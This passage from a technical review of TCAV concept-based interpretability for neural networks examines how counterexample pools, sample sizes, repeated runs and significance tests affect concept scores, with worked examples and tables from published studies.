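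*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only vectors built from two distinct concepts, partly because a flat boundary is more likely to separate two definite concepts than to separate one concept from everything else. The paper accepts that its vectors therefore represent a relationship between concepts.

### Examples with and without the attribute

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as photographs of the same shirt with and without stripes. Averaging the differences over many pairs cancels everything the two versions share, so the CAV is the average effect of adding stripes. Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose the logit has a standard deviation of 10 across unrelated pictures, but the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only 2. In the linear case, the sensitivity then has a standard deviation of 2 with 50 unrelated pictures on each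 side, and 0.28 with 50 pairs.

Most work uses a looser contrast. Abraham and colleagues say that the direction for their restaurant reviews separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The necktie experiment in *E-TCAV* likewise contrasts photographs with and without a tie. People in ties are mostly men in suits, so unless the analyst matches the photographs on sex and clothing, the CAV will reflect those differences too.

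Nicolson and colleagues ran a comparison in which they changed only the counterexamples. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. The concept images came from a second collection, in which experts had labelled features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They built 30 CAVs per concept from 70 concept images, first against random images and then against images labelled "absent".

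Random counterexamples gave poor classifiers, with held-out accuracies of 50% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. With the "absent" images as counterexamples, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for concepts with opposed meanings were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular blood vessels, at 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared counterexamples are the cause, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. When CAVs are calculated as differences of means, the same counterexample average is subtracted for both concepts. If the regular, irregular and absent groups were equally far apart, the angle between the two CAVs would be 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5.

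The TCAV scores, however, did not differ qualitatively between the two sets of counterexamples. In the linear case, a score changes only if the average melanoma logit of the concept images lies above that of one set of counterexamples and below that of the other. CAVs can therefore change direction considerably without affecting the scores. Despite this agreement, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, because the random images produced inaccurate classifiers and the "absent" images produced CAVs that didn't seem to represent their concepts.

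### Pools from another dataset

The widest comparison of datasets is by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and computed CAVs at its penultimate layer with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). In each collection, they trained a logistic regression for each of the 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images of both collections, to predict from the activations whether an image shows the concept.

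Most of the classifiers worked well. Their average AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. The 32 cosines average 0.087, although the paper's text gives 0.078. The highest is 0.267, for "ceiling", and three are slightly negative.

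| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the different make-up of the collections is responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A difference in frequency alone would not change the direction of a difference-of-means CAV, because under the assumption used earlier it changes only the length. The other content of the pictures is more likely to matter. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, whereas ADE20k has views of whole bedrooms. Each collection therefore contrasts "chair" with a different mix of scenes.

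The experiment provides only limited evidence about TCAV scores. The concept pictures changed along with the counterexamples, so the low cosines can't be attributed to the counterexamples alone. Some of the difference may also come from the fitting, since two classifiers trained on separate halves of ADE20k would disagree somewhat, and the paper gives no figure for that.

The experiment also compared only the CAVs, so how often the scores agree for these 32 concepts is unknown. A cosine of 0.087 is an angle of 85 degrees. If the class weights pointed in a random direction, two CAVs at that angle would give the same score of 0 or 1 in 53% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But real class weights are not random, and the melanoma experiment shows that scores can agree when CAVs don't.

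Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original scene predictions. When they did this, the layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By that measure ADE20k is the better source for this network, though far from perfect. The researchers concede that their advice is hard to follow, because few large collections have concept labels.

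### How far the choice can move a score

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. In their formula for the mean of a difference-of-means CAV, shifting the counterexample mean by some amount shifts the expected CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction. They count any input without the concept as a non-concept example, even pure noise, and in one experiment they contrast "blue" with noise. The resulting CAV can pick up anything that ordinary pictures contain and noise lacks.

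Schnoor and colleagues also tested a worst case. Using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they showed that a manipulated CAV can shift the sensitivities of chosen classes, and so push their TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, without any change to the network. They altered the CAV directly and did not look for real pictures that would produce it, so the result doesn't show how much scores differ between two pools of counterexamples that a careful analyst might choose. They leave a general study of robustness to future work.

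### The case for random counterexamples

The usual argument for random photos is that they are easy to collect. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, whereas large unlabelled collections can supply any number of random pictures. They therefore use random examples throughout, although they mention contrasting concepts as an option. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues add that when counterexamples are easy to collect, it is easy to have as many of them as concept pictures.

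A better argument is that a random pool doesn't favour any concept and can be used for all of them. Suppose an analyst measures stripes and other textures against the same random photos in the linear example. The sensitivities are 2.5 and 4. Their difference, −1.5, is the sensitivity she would get from contrasting stripes with other textures directly, because the pool's average cancels. With one shared pool she can recover any comparison between concepts, whereas she can't work out from the direct contrast how either concept compares with ordinary photos. This works only if she uses unscaled difference-of-means CAVs and keeps the sensitivities, since the two TCAV scores are both 1 and she can't recover the comparison from them.

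Random pools are not completely neutral. Each is random only with respect to the collection it comes from, as the low cosines between ADE20k and Pascal suggest. The concept sets may also differ from the pool in unequal ways. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the grass pictures are ordinary outdoor photos, the close-up framing can raise or lower the score for stripes but not the one for grass. In a specialised field such as skin lesions, random pictures may resemble the concept pictures so closely that the classifier hardly separates them. An analyst who suspects any of these problems can repeat the test with a deliberately different pool. If the score crosses 0.5, she should report both results with their counterexamples, for example "1 against random photos, 0 against other textures".

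## How sample sizes and repeated runs change the score

After choosing the concept, the layer and the pool of counterexamples, an analyst still has to choose four numbers. Each controls a different error, and two also change the expected score.

| Number | Typical values | Error that a larger number reduces | Does it move the expected score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class inputs scored | 50 to 150 | Chance in which members of the class she tests | No |
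| Concept examples | 30 to 120 | Chance in which concept pictures she collected | Yes |
| Counterexamples per run | 10 to 300 | Chance in which counterexamples a run draws | Yes |
| Runs | 4 to 500 | Scatter between runs | No, if each run keeps its size |

### Class inputs

The score is a share of images, so it has the same sampling error as an opinion poll. If the images are a random sample of the class and the CAV stays fixed, a score of p on m images has a standard error of

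√(p(1 − p)/m)

A score of 0.7 on 50 images has a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 0.065, so the range within two standard errors is 0.57 to 0.83. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 525 images.

The formula gives an error of zero for a score of exactly 1, which is too low. If all 50 images have a positive sensitivity, the share in the whole class could still be about 0.94, because 50 images drawn from such a class would all be positive about 5% of the time. Captum's film-review tutorial scores three sentences, so by the same reasoning a score of 1 there is compatible with a true share of 0.37.

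More runs don't reduce the error from using a limited number of images, because every run scores the same images. Suppose the runs scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that this scatter is unrelated to the image-sampling error. With 50 images and 20 runs, the combined standard error is at most about 0.069. Increasing the runs to 500 lowers it only to 0.065, while keeping 20 runs and scoring 200 images lowers it to 0.039. If only a linear map follows the layer, however, all inputs have the same sensitivity, so adding images doesn't change the score.

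### Concept examples

Labelled concept pictures are scarce, so analysts often reuse the same ones in every run and redraw only the counterexamples, as Wenkmann and Garreau do in their main analysis. The variation in scores between these runs therefore doesn't include error from the concept pictures.

The linear example from the previous section shows roughly how large that error can be. In that example, the zebra logit has the gradient (1, −0.5) for every image. Suppose the two numbers in the activation vary independently, with variances of 9 and 16, among both concept pictures and counterexamples. The dot product of the gradient with one picture's activation then has a variance of 1² × 9 + 0.5² × 16 = 13. With n₁ counterexamples and n₂ concept pictures, the sensitivity for a difference-of-means CAV has a variance of 13/n₁ + 13/n₂. The table uses 50 concept pictures.

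| Counterexamples | Standard deviation of the sensitivity | Part visible when runs reuse the concept pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.51 | 0 |

With 1,000 counterexamples per run, the standard deviation across the analyst's runs is 0.11. It would be 0.52 if each run also used a different set of 50 striped pictures. Schnoor and colleagues' *α-TCAV* also describes this variation from the concept pictures, which is the concept examples' term in the covariance formula from the previous section. Extra counterexamples don't reduce it. The analyst can estimate it by also resampling the concept pictures in each run, drawing 50 from her 50 with replacement.

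Wenkmann and Garreau separately tested the effect of concept set size. They drew subsets of different sizes from one concept pool, kept the procedure for the counterexamples fixed, and used image, tabular, text and vision-language models. Larger subsets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities. The variance of the TCAV score also fell, but less smoothly. They caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

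### Counterexamples per run

As the number N of counterexamples grows and the concept examples stay the same, a CAV trained with logistic regression approaches a limit. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the CAV's difference from this limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a multivariate normal distribution whose spread doesn't depend on N. The variance of each entry of the CAV therefore falls as 1/N, so ten times as many counterexamples give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation.

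The proof assumes that the CAV has a limit, that counterexamples surround the average concept example in activation space, and that very large activations are rare. A difference-of-means CAV needs fewer assumptions because, with fixed concept examples, the covariance formula gives the 1/N law exactly.

The sensitivity of a given input follows the same 1/N law as the CAV, because it is the sum of the CAV's entries weighted by the gradient.

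The experiments varied N from 10 to 300. At each value, Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 CAVs on counterexamples from a large pool, measured how much the CAVs and the scores varied, and repeated this 10 times. They covered four kinds of data:

- **Images:** ResNet-50 and several other classifiers, with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted".
- **Tables:** a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
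- **Text:** a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, and the chat model SmolLM2, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- **Images with text:** CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, and LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures. CLIP has no class logits, so they used the match between a zebra picture and the caption "a photo of a zebra".

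They conclude that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N in every setting, while the variance of the TCAV score stays about constant in most. The curves they fitted to their results, of the form a/N + b, vary more between settings than this conclusion suggests. If variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would fall 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300. The figures below are calculated from the fitted curves.

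| Model and layer | Classifier | Fall in CAV variance | Standard deviation of the score, N = 10 | Same, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 7-fold | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Support vector machine | 1.6-fold | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 21-fold | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 5-fold | 0.24 | 0.15 |
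| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Support vector machine | 1.9-fold | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Difference of means | 30-fold | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The score keeps getting steadier as N grows when CAVs are computed by difference of means. CAVs from support vector machines hardly settle over this range, so their scores are unlikely to settle either. The score does level off, but how much of this an analyst sees depends heavily on the classifier.

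Schnoor and colleagues point out that adding counterexamples without adding concept examples can raise held-out accuracy even if the classifier hasn't learned the concept. With 50 concept examples and 1,000 counterexamples, a classifier that always answers "not the concept" is right in 95% of cases.

### Why the score can stay unsteady

Wenkmann and Garreau's explanation is that some class inputs, which they call borderline points, have a sensitivity at or near zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. Since all the inputs share one CAV, borderline points can flip together, and their effects don't average out.

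How much the score varies between runs depends on whether these sensitivities are exactly zero in the limit or only close to it. Suppose 20% of the zebra images have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero, and their sensitivities are all positive in half the runs and all negative in the other half. The score then differs by 0.2 between the two halves, so its standard deviation is 0.1, whether N is 100 or a million.

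Suppose instead that the limiting sensitivities are spread evenly from −1 to 3, which gives a score of 0.75, and that an error in the CAV shifts them all by the same amount. A shift of 0.2 changes the sign for 5% of the images. If the standard deviation of the shift is 2/√N, the standard deviation of the score is 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 at N = 100 and 0.025 at N = 400. The variance of the score then falls as 1/N, as the CAV's does, even though some images always have sensitivities near zero.

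A permanent floor therefore requires a group of inputs whose sensitivities average exactly zero but still vary from run to run, which seems unlikely in a deep network. The fitted floor for logistic regression at ResNet's layer2 would correspond to about 7% of the images flipping together, and the one for BERT to about 30%. It is more likely that these inputs' average sensitivities are only close to zero, in which case the variance would start to fall again at some N beyond 300.

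### The expected score moves too

Sample size affects the average score as well as how far scores scatter around it. The effect on the average is easier to overlook because repeated runs don't reveal it.

Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model for one input. Let μ be the sensitivity that the input would have with unlimited examples, and σ the noise from a single example. With N examples behind the CAV, the sensitivity follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N. The input's vote is 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expected vote is the probability of a positive sensitivity:

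Φ(√N · μ/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. If every run reuses the same concept pictures, N counts only the counterexamples.

For a weak concept with μ/σ = 0.05 and N = 50, √50 × 0.05 is 0.354, and Φ(0.354) is 0.64. The same formula gives the other entries.

| μ/σ | N = 50 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | 20 runs of 50 |
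|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The weak concept's score rises from 0.64 to 0.94 with no change in the model. Anyone who reads the score as importance would report that a marginal concept had become a major one. The last column uses as many examples as the one before it, but splits them into 20 runs and averages the votes. Each run has only 50 examples, so the expected score returns to 0.64.

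Differences in sample size can also distort comparisons between concepts. A concept with μ/σ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples has an expected score of 0.94, slightly higher than the 0.92 expected for a concept with four times the signal (μ/σ = 0.2) but only 50 examples.

The expected score for a whole class is the average of these expected votes over its images, and it can cross 0.5 as N grows. Suppose μ/σ is 0.05 for 60% of the zebra images and −0.5 for the other 40%. The vote is almost always 0 for the strongly negative images, even at N = 50, but it is reliably 1 for the weakly positive images only when N is large. The expected score is 0.38 at N = 50, 0.46 at N = 200 and 0.57 at N = 1,000. On the usual reading, the concept counts against "zebra" at the two smaller sample sizes and towards it at the largest.

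The same model supports the suspicion about borderline points. For an input with μ/σ = 0.01, the variance of the vote falls only from 0.250 at N = 10 to 0.245 at N = 300, which would look like a plateau on a chart, but it falls below 0.001 by N = 100,000.

The theorem above supports the model's bell curve, at least for large N. A fixed μ is accurate for difference-of-means CAVs, but the average direction of a fitted classifier can change with N, which the model does not account for. Schnoor and colleagues' simulations match the formulas closely, but they draw their data from the same model, so they mainly check the algebra. Their test on bird photographs is more informative about real networks. They redrew difference-of-means CAVs 250 times at each sample size (40, 160 and 400) for ten attributes and ten species. The variance of the CAVs fell approximately as 1/N. The variance of the class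 scores also fell, but generally more slowly.

### One large run or many small ones

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means and as many counterexamples as practical when the CAV itself must be stable, for example to steer a model or remove a bias. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging several runs of modest size. When they tested this by dividing 2,000 random images into more and more runs, the variance of the average score fell. Doubling the number of runs doubles the number of classifiers to train, which took about 1.5 times as long in their experiments.

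Averaging s independent runs of the same size divides the variance by s. But if the total number of examples is fixed, adding runs leaves fewer examples for each, and the expected score moves towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues therefore dispute the practice of splitting the examples across runs. The next table applies their formulas to 1,000 examples and the weak concept with μ/σ = 0.05. This concept's vote would be 1 with unlimited examples, so the last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from 1.

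| Split | Expected score | Standard deviation | Typical distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 5 runs of 200 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 20 runs of 50 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Splitting halves the standard deviation but makes the answer worse. Wenkmann and Garreau's chart for this test plots only the variance, so it can't show that the answer gets worse.

For a truly neutral concept (μ = 0), by contrast, one large run returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, however many examples it uses, while the average of 20 runs stays near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Splitting the examples across runs therefore helps prevent overconfidence about neutral concepts, but it makes weak concepts look more neutral than they are. Schnoor and colleagues propose training a single CAV on all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no votes with a smooth score, which a later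 section examines.

An analyst who prefers repeated runs can avoid most of the trouble by using the same number of examples in every run and drawing fresh examples for each. Ten runs of 50 examples and forty runs of 50 give the same expected score, but the score from forty runs varies less. She should report the run size along with the score, because a colleague who uses runs of 200 is estimating a different number.

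### What the linear classifier contributes

*E-TCAV* attributes much of the variation between runs to the classifier. It compares linear support vector machines with difference-of-means CAVs. The entries are average standard deviations of the TCAV scores, first for the difference of means and then for the support vector machine.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
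| CelebA (faces) | 0.000 / 0.042 | 0.003 / 0.149 | 0.000 / 0.082 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.111 / 0.268 | 0.229 / 0.314 | 0.123 / 0.251 |
| ImageNet (everyday photos) | 0.047 / 0.134 | 0.079 / 0.127 | 0.040 / 0.120 |
| SCDB (artificial shapes) | 0.123 / 0.120 | 0.070 / 0.132 | 0.106 / 0.095 |

The difference of means is steadier than the support vector machine in ten of the twelve cases. It is also steadier in a test on toxic comments with the language model RoBERTa, where the standard deviations are 0.000 and 0.162, respectively. For skin lesions with ResNet-50, it takes an average of about six support vector machine runs to be as steady as one difference-of-means run. But even with the difference of means, standard deviations on the skin lesion dataset are between 0.11 and 0.23, so the classifier causes only part of the variation.

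The average p-values mostly fall too. For skin lesions, they go from 0.115 to 0.025 with Inception and from 0.170 to 0.081 with DenseNet. They fall partly because the t-test takes the smaller scatter into account.

*E-TCAV* attributes the difference to which examples each method relies on. The average uses every counterexample equally, whereas a support vector machine depends on the examples closest to its boundary, and these change with each draw. Another reason comes from the standard equations for a support vector machine, which give no weight to counterexamples well beyond the margin and require the total weight of the counterexamples to equal that of the concept examples. Each concept example has a maximum weight, so 50 of them cap the combined weight of the counterexamples, whether there are 50 counterexamples or 5,000.

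The theory also has a gap for the hinge loss, the penalty that a support vector machine minimises. Wenkmann and Garreau state a 1/N law for this loss, but they average it over all examples. As N grows, a fixed concept set's share of the average shrinks towards zero, so the limiting loss has no term for the concept. A CAV of length zero, which has no direction, minimises that limiting loss, so the theorem is little guide to how CAVs trained with the hinge loss behave in practice. Giving the concept set and the other examples equal total weight would remove the problem.

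Other settings matter less, at least in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests on the census model. Different random starting points for the classifier made almost no difference. The choice of optimiser and the scaling of the activations changed the size of the variance but not its downward trend. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, made logistic CAVs less variable. Some of that reduction could be due to shorter CAVs, but the variance of the scores also fell, and scores don't depend on CAV length. A very strong penalty also turns the logistic CAV towards the difference of means, which would fit the pattern in the earlier table.

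### Steady scores that may be wrong

Low variance isn't evidence that a CAV points towards its concept, because an analyst could get the same score every time by ignoring the examples and reusing one arbitrary direction. Wenkmann and Garreau say their analysis concerns stability and doesn't determine which classifier works best.

In the ImageNet results in *E-TCAV*, difference-of-means scores for ResNet and Inception varied about a third as much as scores from support vector machines. But at many layers, the difference-of-means scores agreed less with the score at the penultimate layer.

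| Layer | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| ResNet-50, layer3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_6e | 0.438 | 0.722 |

*E-TCAV* suggests that the difference of means may give an inferior direction on such complex data, and recommends support vector machines there. Agreement between layers doesn't prove correctness, because a network may use a concept differently at different depths. The comparison therefore doesn't show which classifier is right, and it may not be the steadier one.

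DenseNet on the face photographs is a more extreme example. With difference-of-means CAVs, the scores varied by only 0.003 on average from run to run. But the agreement between the last dense layer and the pooling layer was 0.200, so their scores differed by 0.8 on average. An analyst who looked at only one of these layers would see almost no scatter and feel sure of her result, and more runs would not resolve the disagreement between the layers.

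## Significance tests and the value that means no effect

Analysts whose scores vary between runs usually use a significance test. The test compares the average score with the value expected if the concept had no effect, so they first need to know that value. The original paper, its software and later tools treat that value differently.

### The original test and the software

Kim and colleagues added a test because any set of pictures produces a CAV, even a set picked at random. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from their repeated runs, typically 500. The null hypothesis is an average of 0.5. For R runs with mean m and standard deviation s,

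t = (m − 0.5) ÷ (s/√R)

A t-statistic far from zero gives a small p-value. Kim and colleagues accept a concept if p is below α/2, where α is the chosen rate of false positives. They divide by 2 as a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses.

The official code uses a different test. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares the concept's scores at each layer with the scores of random CAVs at that layer. It uses a threshold of 0.05, with no Bonferroni correction.

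Testing against random CAVs instead of a fixed 0.5 can change whether a result is significant. Suppose a concept's TCAV scores average 0.6 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores from 30 random CAVs average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Against the fixed value, t is 5.5 and p is below 0.001. Against the random CAVs, t is 1.7 and p is about 0.09, because this test also includes the uncertainty in the random average.

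The function also draws every non-significant result as a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk, whatever the actual score. A reader who overlooks the asterisk will see a score near 0, which is usually read to mean that the concept opposes the class.

Captum's image tutorial compares each score with 1 minus itself, although it appears to compare stripes with random CAVs. It trains four classifiers, each on striped pictures and one random set, and takes both the "striped" and "random" scores from them. In each classifier, the CAV for the random set is the striped CAV reversed, so its score is 1 minus the striped score.

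The tutorial's method amounts to testing against 0.5 while counting every run twice. It uses a function from the Python library SciPy that assumes two independent samples. For four scores with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a proper test against 0.5 gives p = 0.14, but the tutorial's method gives p = 0.03. If the true average were 0.5 and the four scores were independent and normally distributed, the tutorial's method would report a significant result about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

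### Why random CAVs average 0.5

Suppose an analyst draws two random sets of the same size and calls one the concept set and the other the counterexamples. If she swaps the labels, the CAV reverses and every sensitivity changes sign, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Both labellings are equally likely, so random scores average 0.5.

*Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's model-analysis tool LIT, says the reference point from random examples is usually near 0.5 for a well-calibrated classifier. The swapping argument doesn't depend on calibration, but it does require that sensitivities are never exactly zero, because a zero counts as non-positive in both directions. If 20% of the zebra images have a gradient of zero, random CAVs average 0.4. A test against 0.5 could then find that random concepts oppose the class. A comparison with random CAVs would avoid this error,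 which is the best argument for the official code's approach.

Individual random scores can be far from 0.5 even when they average 0.5. If only a linear map follows the layer, half of them are 1 and half are 0. The average score of 30 independent random CAVs then has a standard error of 0.09, so it could easily be 0.4 or 0.6. Nicolson and colleagues don't run TCAV at such layers, because the method relies on sensitivities that differ between images.

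The t-test also can't be computed when all runs give the same score, as they often do at these layers, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is then zero. One alternative is to count how many runs agree. If each run were equally likely to score 0 or 1, four runs would all agree 12.5% of the time, and six would all agree about 3% of the time. Four unanimous runs are therefore not significant at 0.05. This test still assumes that the runs are independent, which they usually aren't.

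### Every run uses the same concept pictures

Analysts usually reuse the same concept pictures in every run, so the t-test accounts for variation in the counterexamples but not in the concept examples. With enough runs, it will detect almost any difference between these particular pictures and the pool of counterexamples, including one that arose by chance.

The problem is easy to quantify for a difference-of-means CAV when only a linear map follows the layer. A run scores 1 if the concept pictures have a higher average zebra logit than that run's counterexamples. If both sets contain 50 pictures, the expected score over repeated runs is therefore a percentile rank, the share of random batches of 50 whose average zebra logit is lower than that of the concept pictures.

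A "concept" made of 50 random pictures has a percentile rank that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its repeated-run score is usually well away from 0.5. The table shows how often this meaningless concept would be significant at the 0.05 level in a t-test against 0.5, counting unanimous runs as significant.

| Runs | Random concept sets that pass the test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
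| 30 | 65% |
| 500 | 91% |

More runs make the problem worse, because they measure the same accidental difference more precisely. Comparing against random CAVs doesn't solve it if both picture sets change for every random CAV, because the random scores then average out to 0.5 while those of the fixed concept set don't. Resampling the 50 concept pictures in each run doesn't solve it either, because the resamples still centre on the same 50 pictures.

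For a fairer comparison, the analyst can treat random sets exactly like the concept set. She draws, say, 100 random sets, keeps each one fixed through 30 runs, and computes a repeated-run score for each set. She then counts how many of these scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score. This requires 3,000 extra CAVs, which take little compute with the difference of means.

The linear case doesn't require the extra CAVs, because the scores of random sets are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A repeated-run score of 0.97 has a two-sided p-value of 0.06, since 3% of random sets score higher and another 3% score below 0.03. The t-test on 500 runs with this average would give t = 62 and a p-value of practically zero. Reading the score as a percentile is valid only if the counterexample batches are the same size as the concept set, because larger batches push scores towards 0 or 1.

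At layers followed by nonlinear steps, the false-positive rates will differ from those in the table. The runs are still dependent on each other because they all use the same concept pictures.

### Significance and size

Even a valid p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation across runs is 0.1. The 95% intervals below account only for the variation between runs.

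| Runs | t | p-value | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.048 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| 500 | 4.47 | 0.00001 | 0.51 to 0.53 |

The score is 0.52 in every row. With 10 runs, the analyst can't distinguish it from 0.5. With 500, she can be almost certain that the average over further runs is above 0.5, though only slightly. The interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows both how far the score is from 0.5 and how precisely the runs estimate it.

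A non-significant result doesn't show that a concept has no effect. LIT's tutorial tests a film-review classifier, finds no significant result for reviews that mention music, and concludes that such mentions don't seem to have any specific effect on predictions of positive sentiment. But with 10 runs, an interval of 0.45 to 0.59 would still allow a modest effect. A concept that strongly raises the logit for half the examples in the class and strongly lowers it for the other half would also score 0.5, no matter how many runs the analyst used.

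In *E-TCAV*'s necktie experiment, the score of 0.533 ± 0.507 from 30 runs was not significant. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would become significant at about 900 runs, but that would show only that slightly more than half of the CAVs point in a direction that raises the logit.

Reporting only significant scores makes effects look larger than they are. With 10 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score has to be above 0.57 or below 0.43 to be significant at the 0.05 level. A concept with a true average of 0.52 would then be reported only when its measured average exaggerates the effect. Kim and colleagues also show only CAVs that passed the test, but they used 500 runs, which makes this bias very small.

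### Many concepts, classes and layers

An analyst who tests 20 concepts on 10 classes at 5 layers runs 1,000 tests. If no concept has any effect and the test works as intended, a threshold of 0.05 gives about 50 false positives. Kim and colleagues' correction for two hypotheses would halve that to about 25. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

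That is strict enough to miss some real effects. Many analysts prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Suppose another 100 tests involve real effects and the analyst detects 80 of them at 0.05. With the 50 false positives, she has 130 significant results, 38% of them false.

Neither correction fixes an invalid test. In the linear example with 500 runs, 82% of the random concept sets would still pass at a threshold of 0.00005. Their p-values are too small because the runs share the same concept pictures.

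Testing several layers gives the analyst more chances to get a significant result by chance. If she tests ten layers and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, she should still correct for ten tests. Results from neighbouring layers are usually related, so ten significant layers are not ten independent confirmations.

### Three meanings of "no effect"

The baseline for "no effect" can be the score from a random direction, from a coherent but irrelevant concept, or from a model that never learned the task. A score can differ from one of these baselines without differing from the others.

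| Null hypothesis | Comparison | What a significant difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The concept does no better than a random direction | CAVs from random picture sets | The concept pictures differ from random pictures in a way that affects the logit |
| The concept does no better than an irrelevant one | CAVs from coherent concepts that should not matter | The effect is larger than what any coherent set of pictures would produce |
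| The model does no better than an untrained one | The same concept in networks with random weights | The effect depends on training |

Most TCAV tests compare a concept with random directions, which is the easiest comparison to pass. In the linear example from the section on counterexamples, stripes and other textures both scored 1 against random photos. A test against random CAVs would therefore show a significant effect on "zebra" for both stripes and dots.

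To test the irrelevant-concept hypothesis, the analyst needs sets of dotted, meshed or woven pictures, each the same size as the striped set and from the same collection. If stripes score higher than all 19 of these concepts, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, provided that stripes would be equally likely to take any rank if they were also irrelevant. Choosing the 19 is difficult because a concept that seems irrelevant to a person may affect the network's output, and including it makes the test harder to pass.

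Kim and colleagues mention earlier work which found that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a prediction, look similar for trained and randomised networks. TCAV scores can have the same problem. If we replace the zebra weights in the linear example with random numbers, their product with the CAV will almost certainly not be zero. With large batches, nearly every run gives the same sign, so the repeated-run score is close to 1 or 0 and is significant under the t-test.

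If positive and negative weights are equally likely, an untrained network has a 50% chance of scoring 1. A score of 1 from one trained network is therefore very weak evidence of learning at this layer, no matter how many CAVs were used. Retraining the network from different starting points gives better evidence, because six networks with random weights would all have sensitivities of the same sign only about 3% of the time. The analyst could also scale the CAVs to length 1 and compare the mean sensitivity with its values in many untrained networks, although training can also change the scale of the logits. The later discussion of tests against known answers covers another baseline, classifiers trained on permuted labels.

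### Published conventions

The number of runs varies even more widely than in the earlier examples. A usage example for the original package on PyPI, the Python package index, uses two random experiments. An example command on GitHub for ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically, uses 40. Other settings also vary.

| Source | Runs | Comparison | Threshold | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Typically 500 | 0.5 | α/2 | All layers of GoogLeNet, some of Inception v3 |
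| Original package | 2 in the PyPI example, 100 by default in *def plot_results()* | Random CAVs | 0.05 | Each layer separately |
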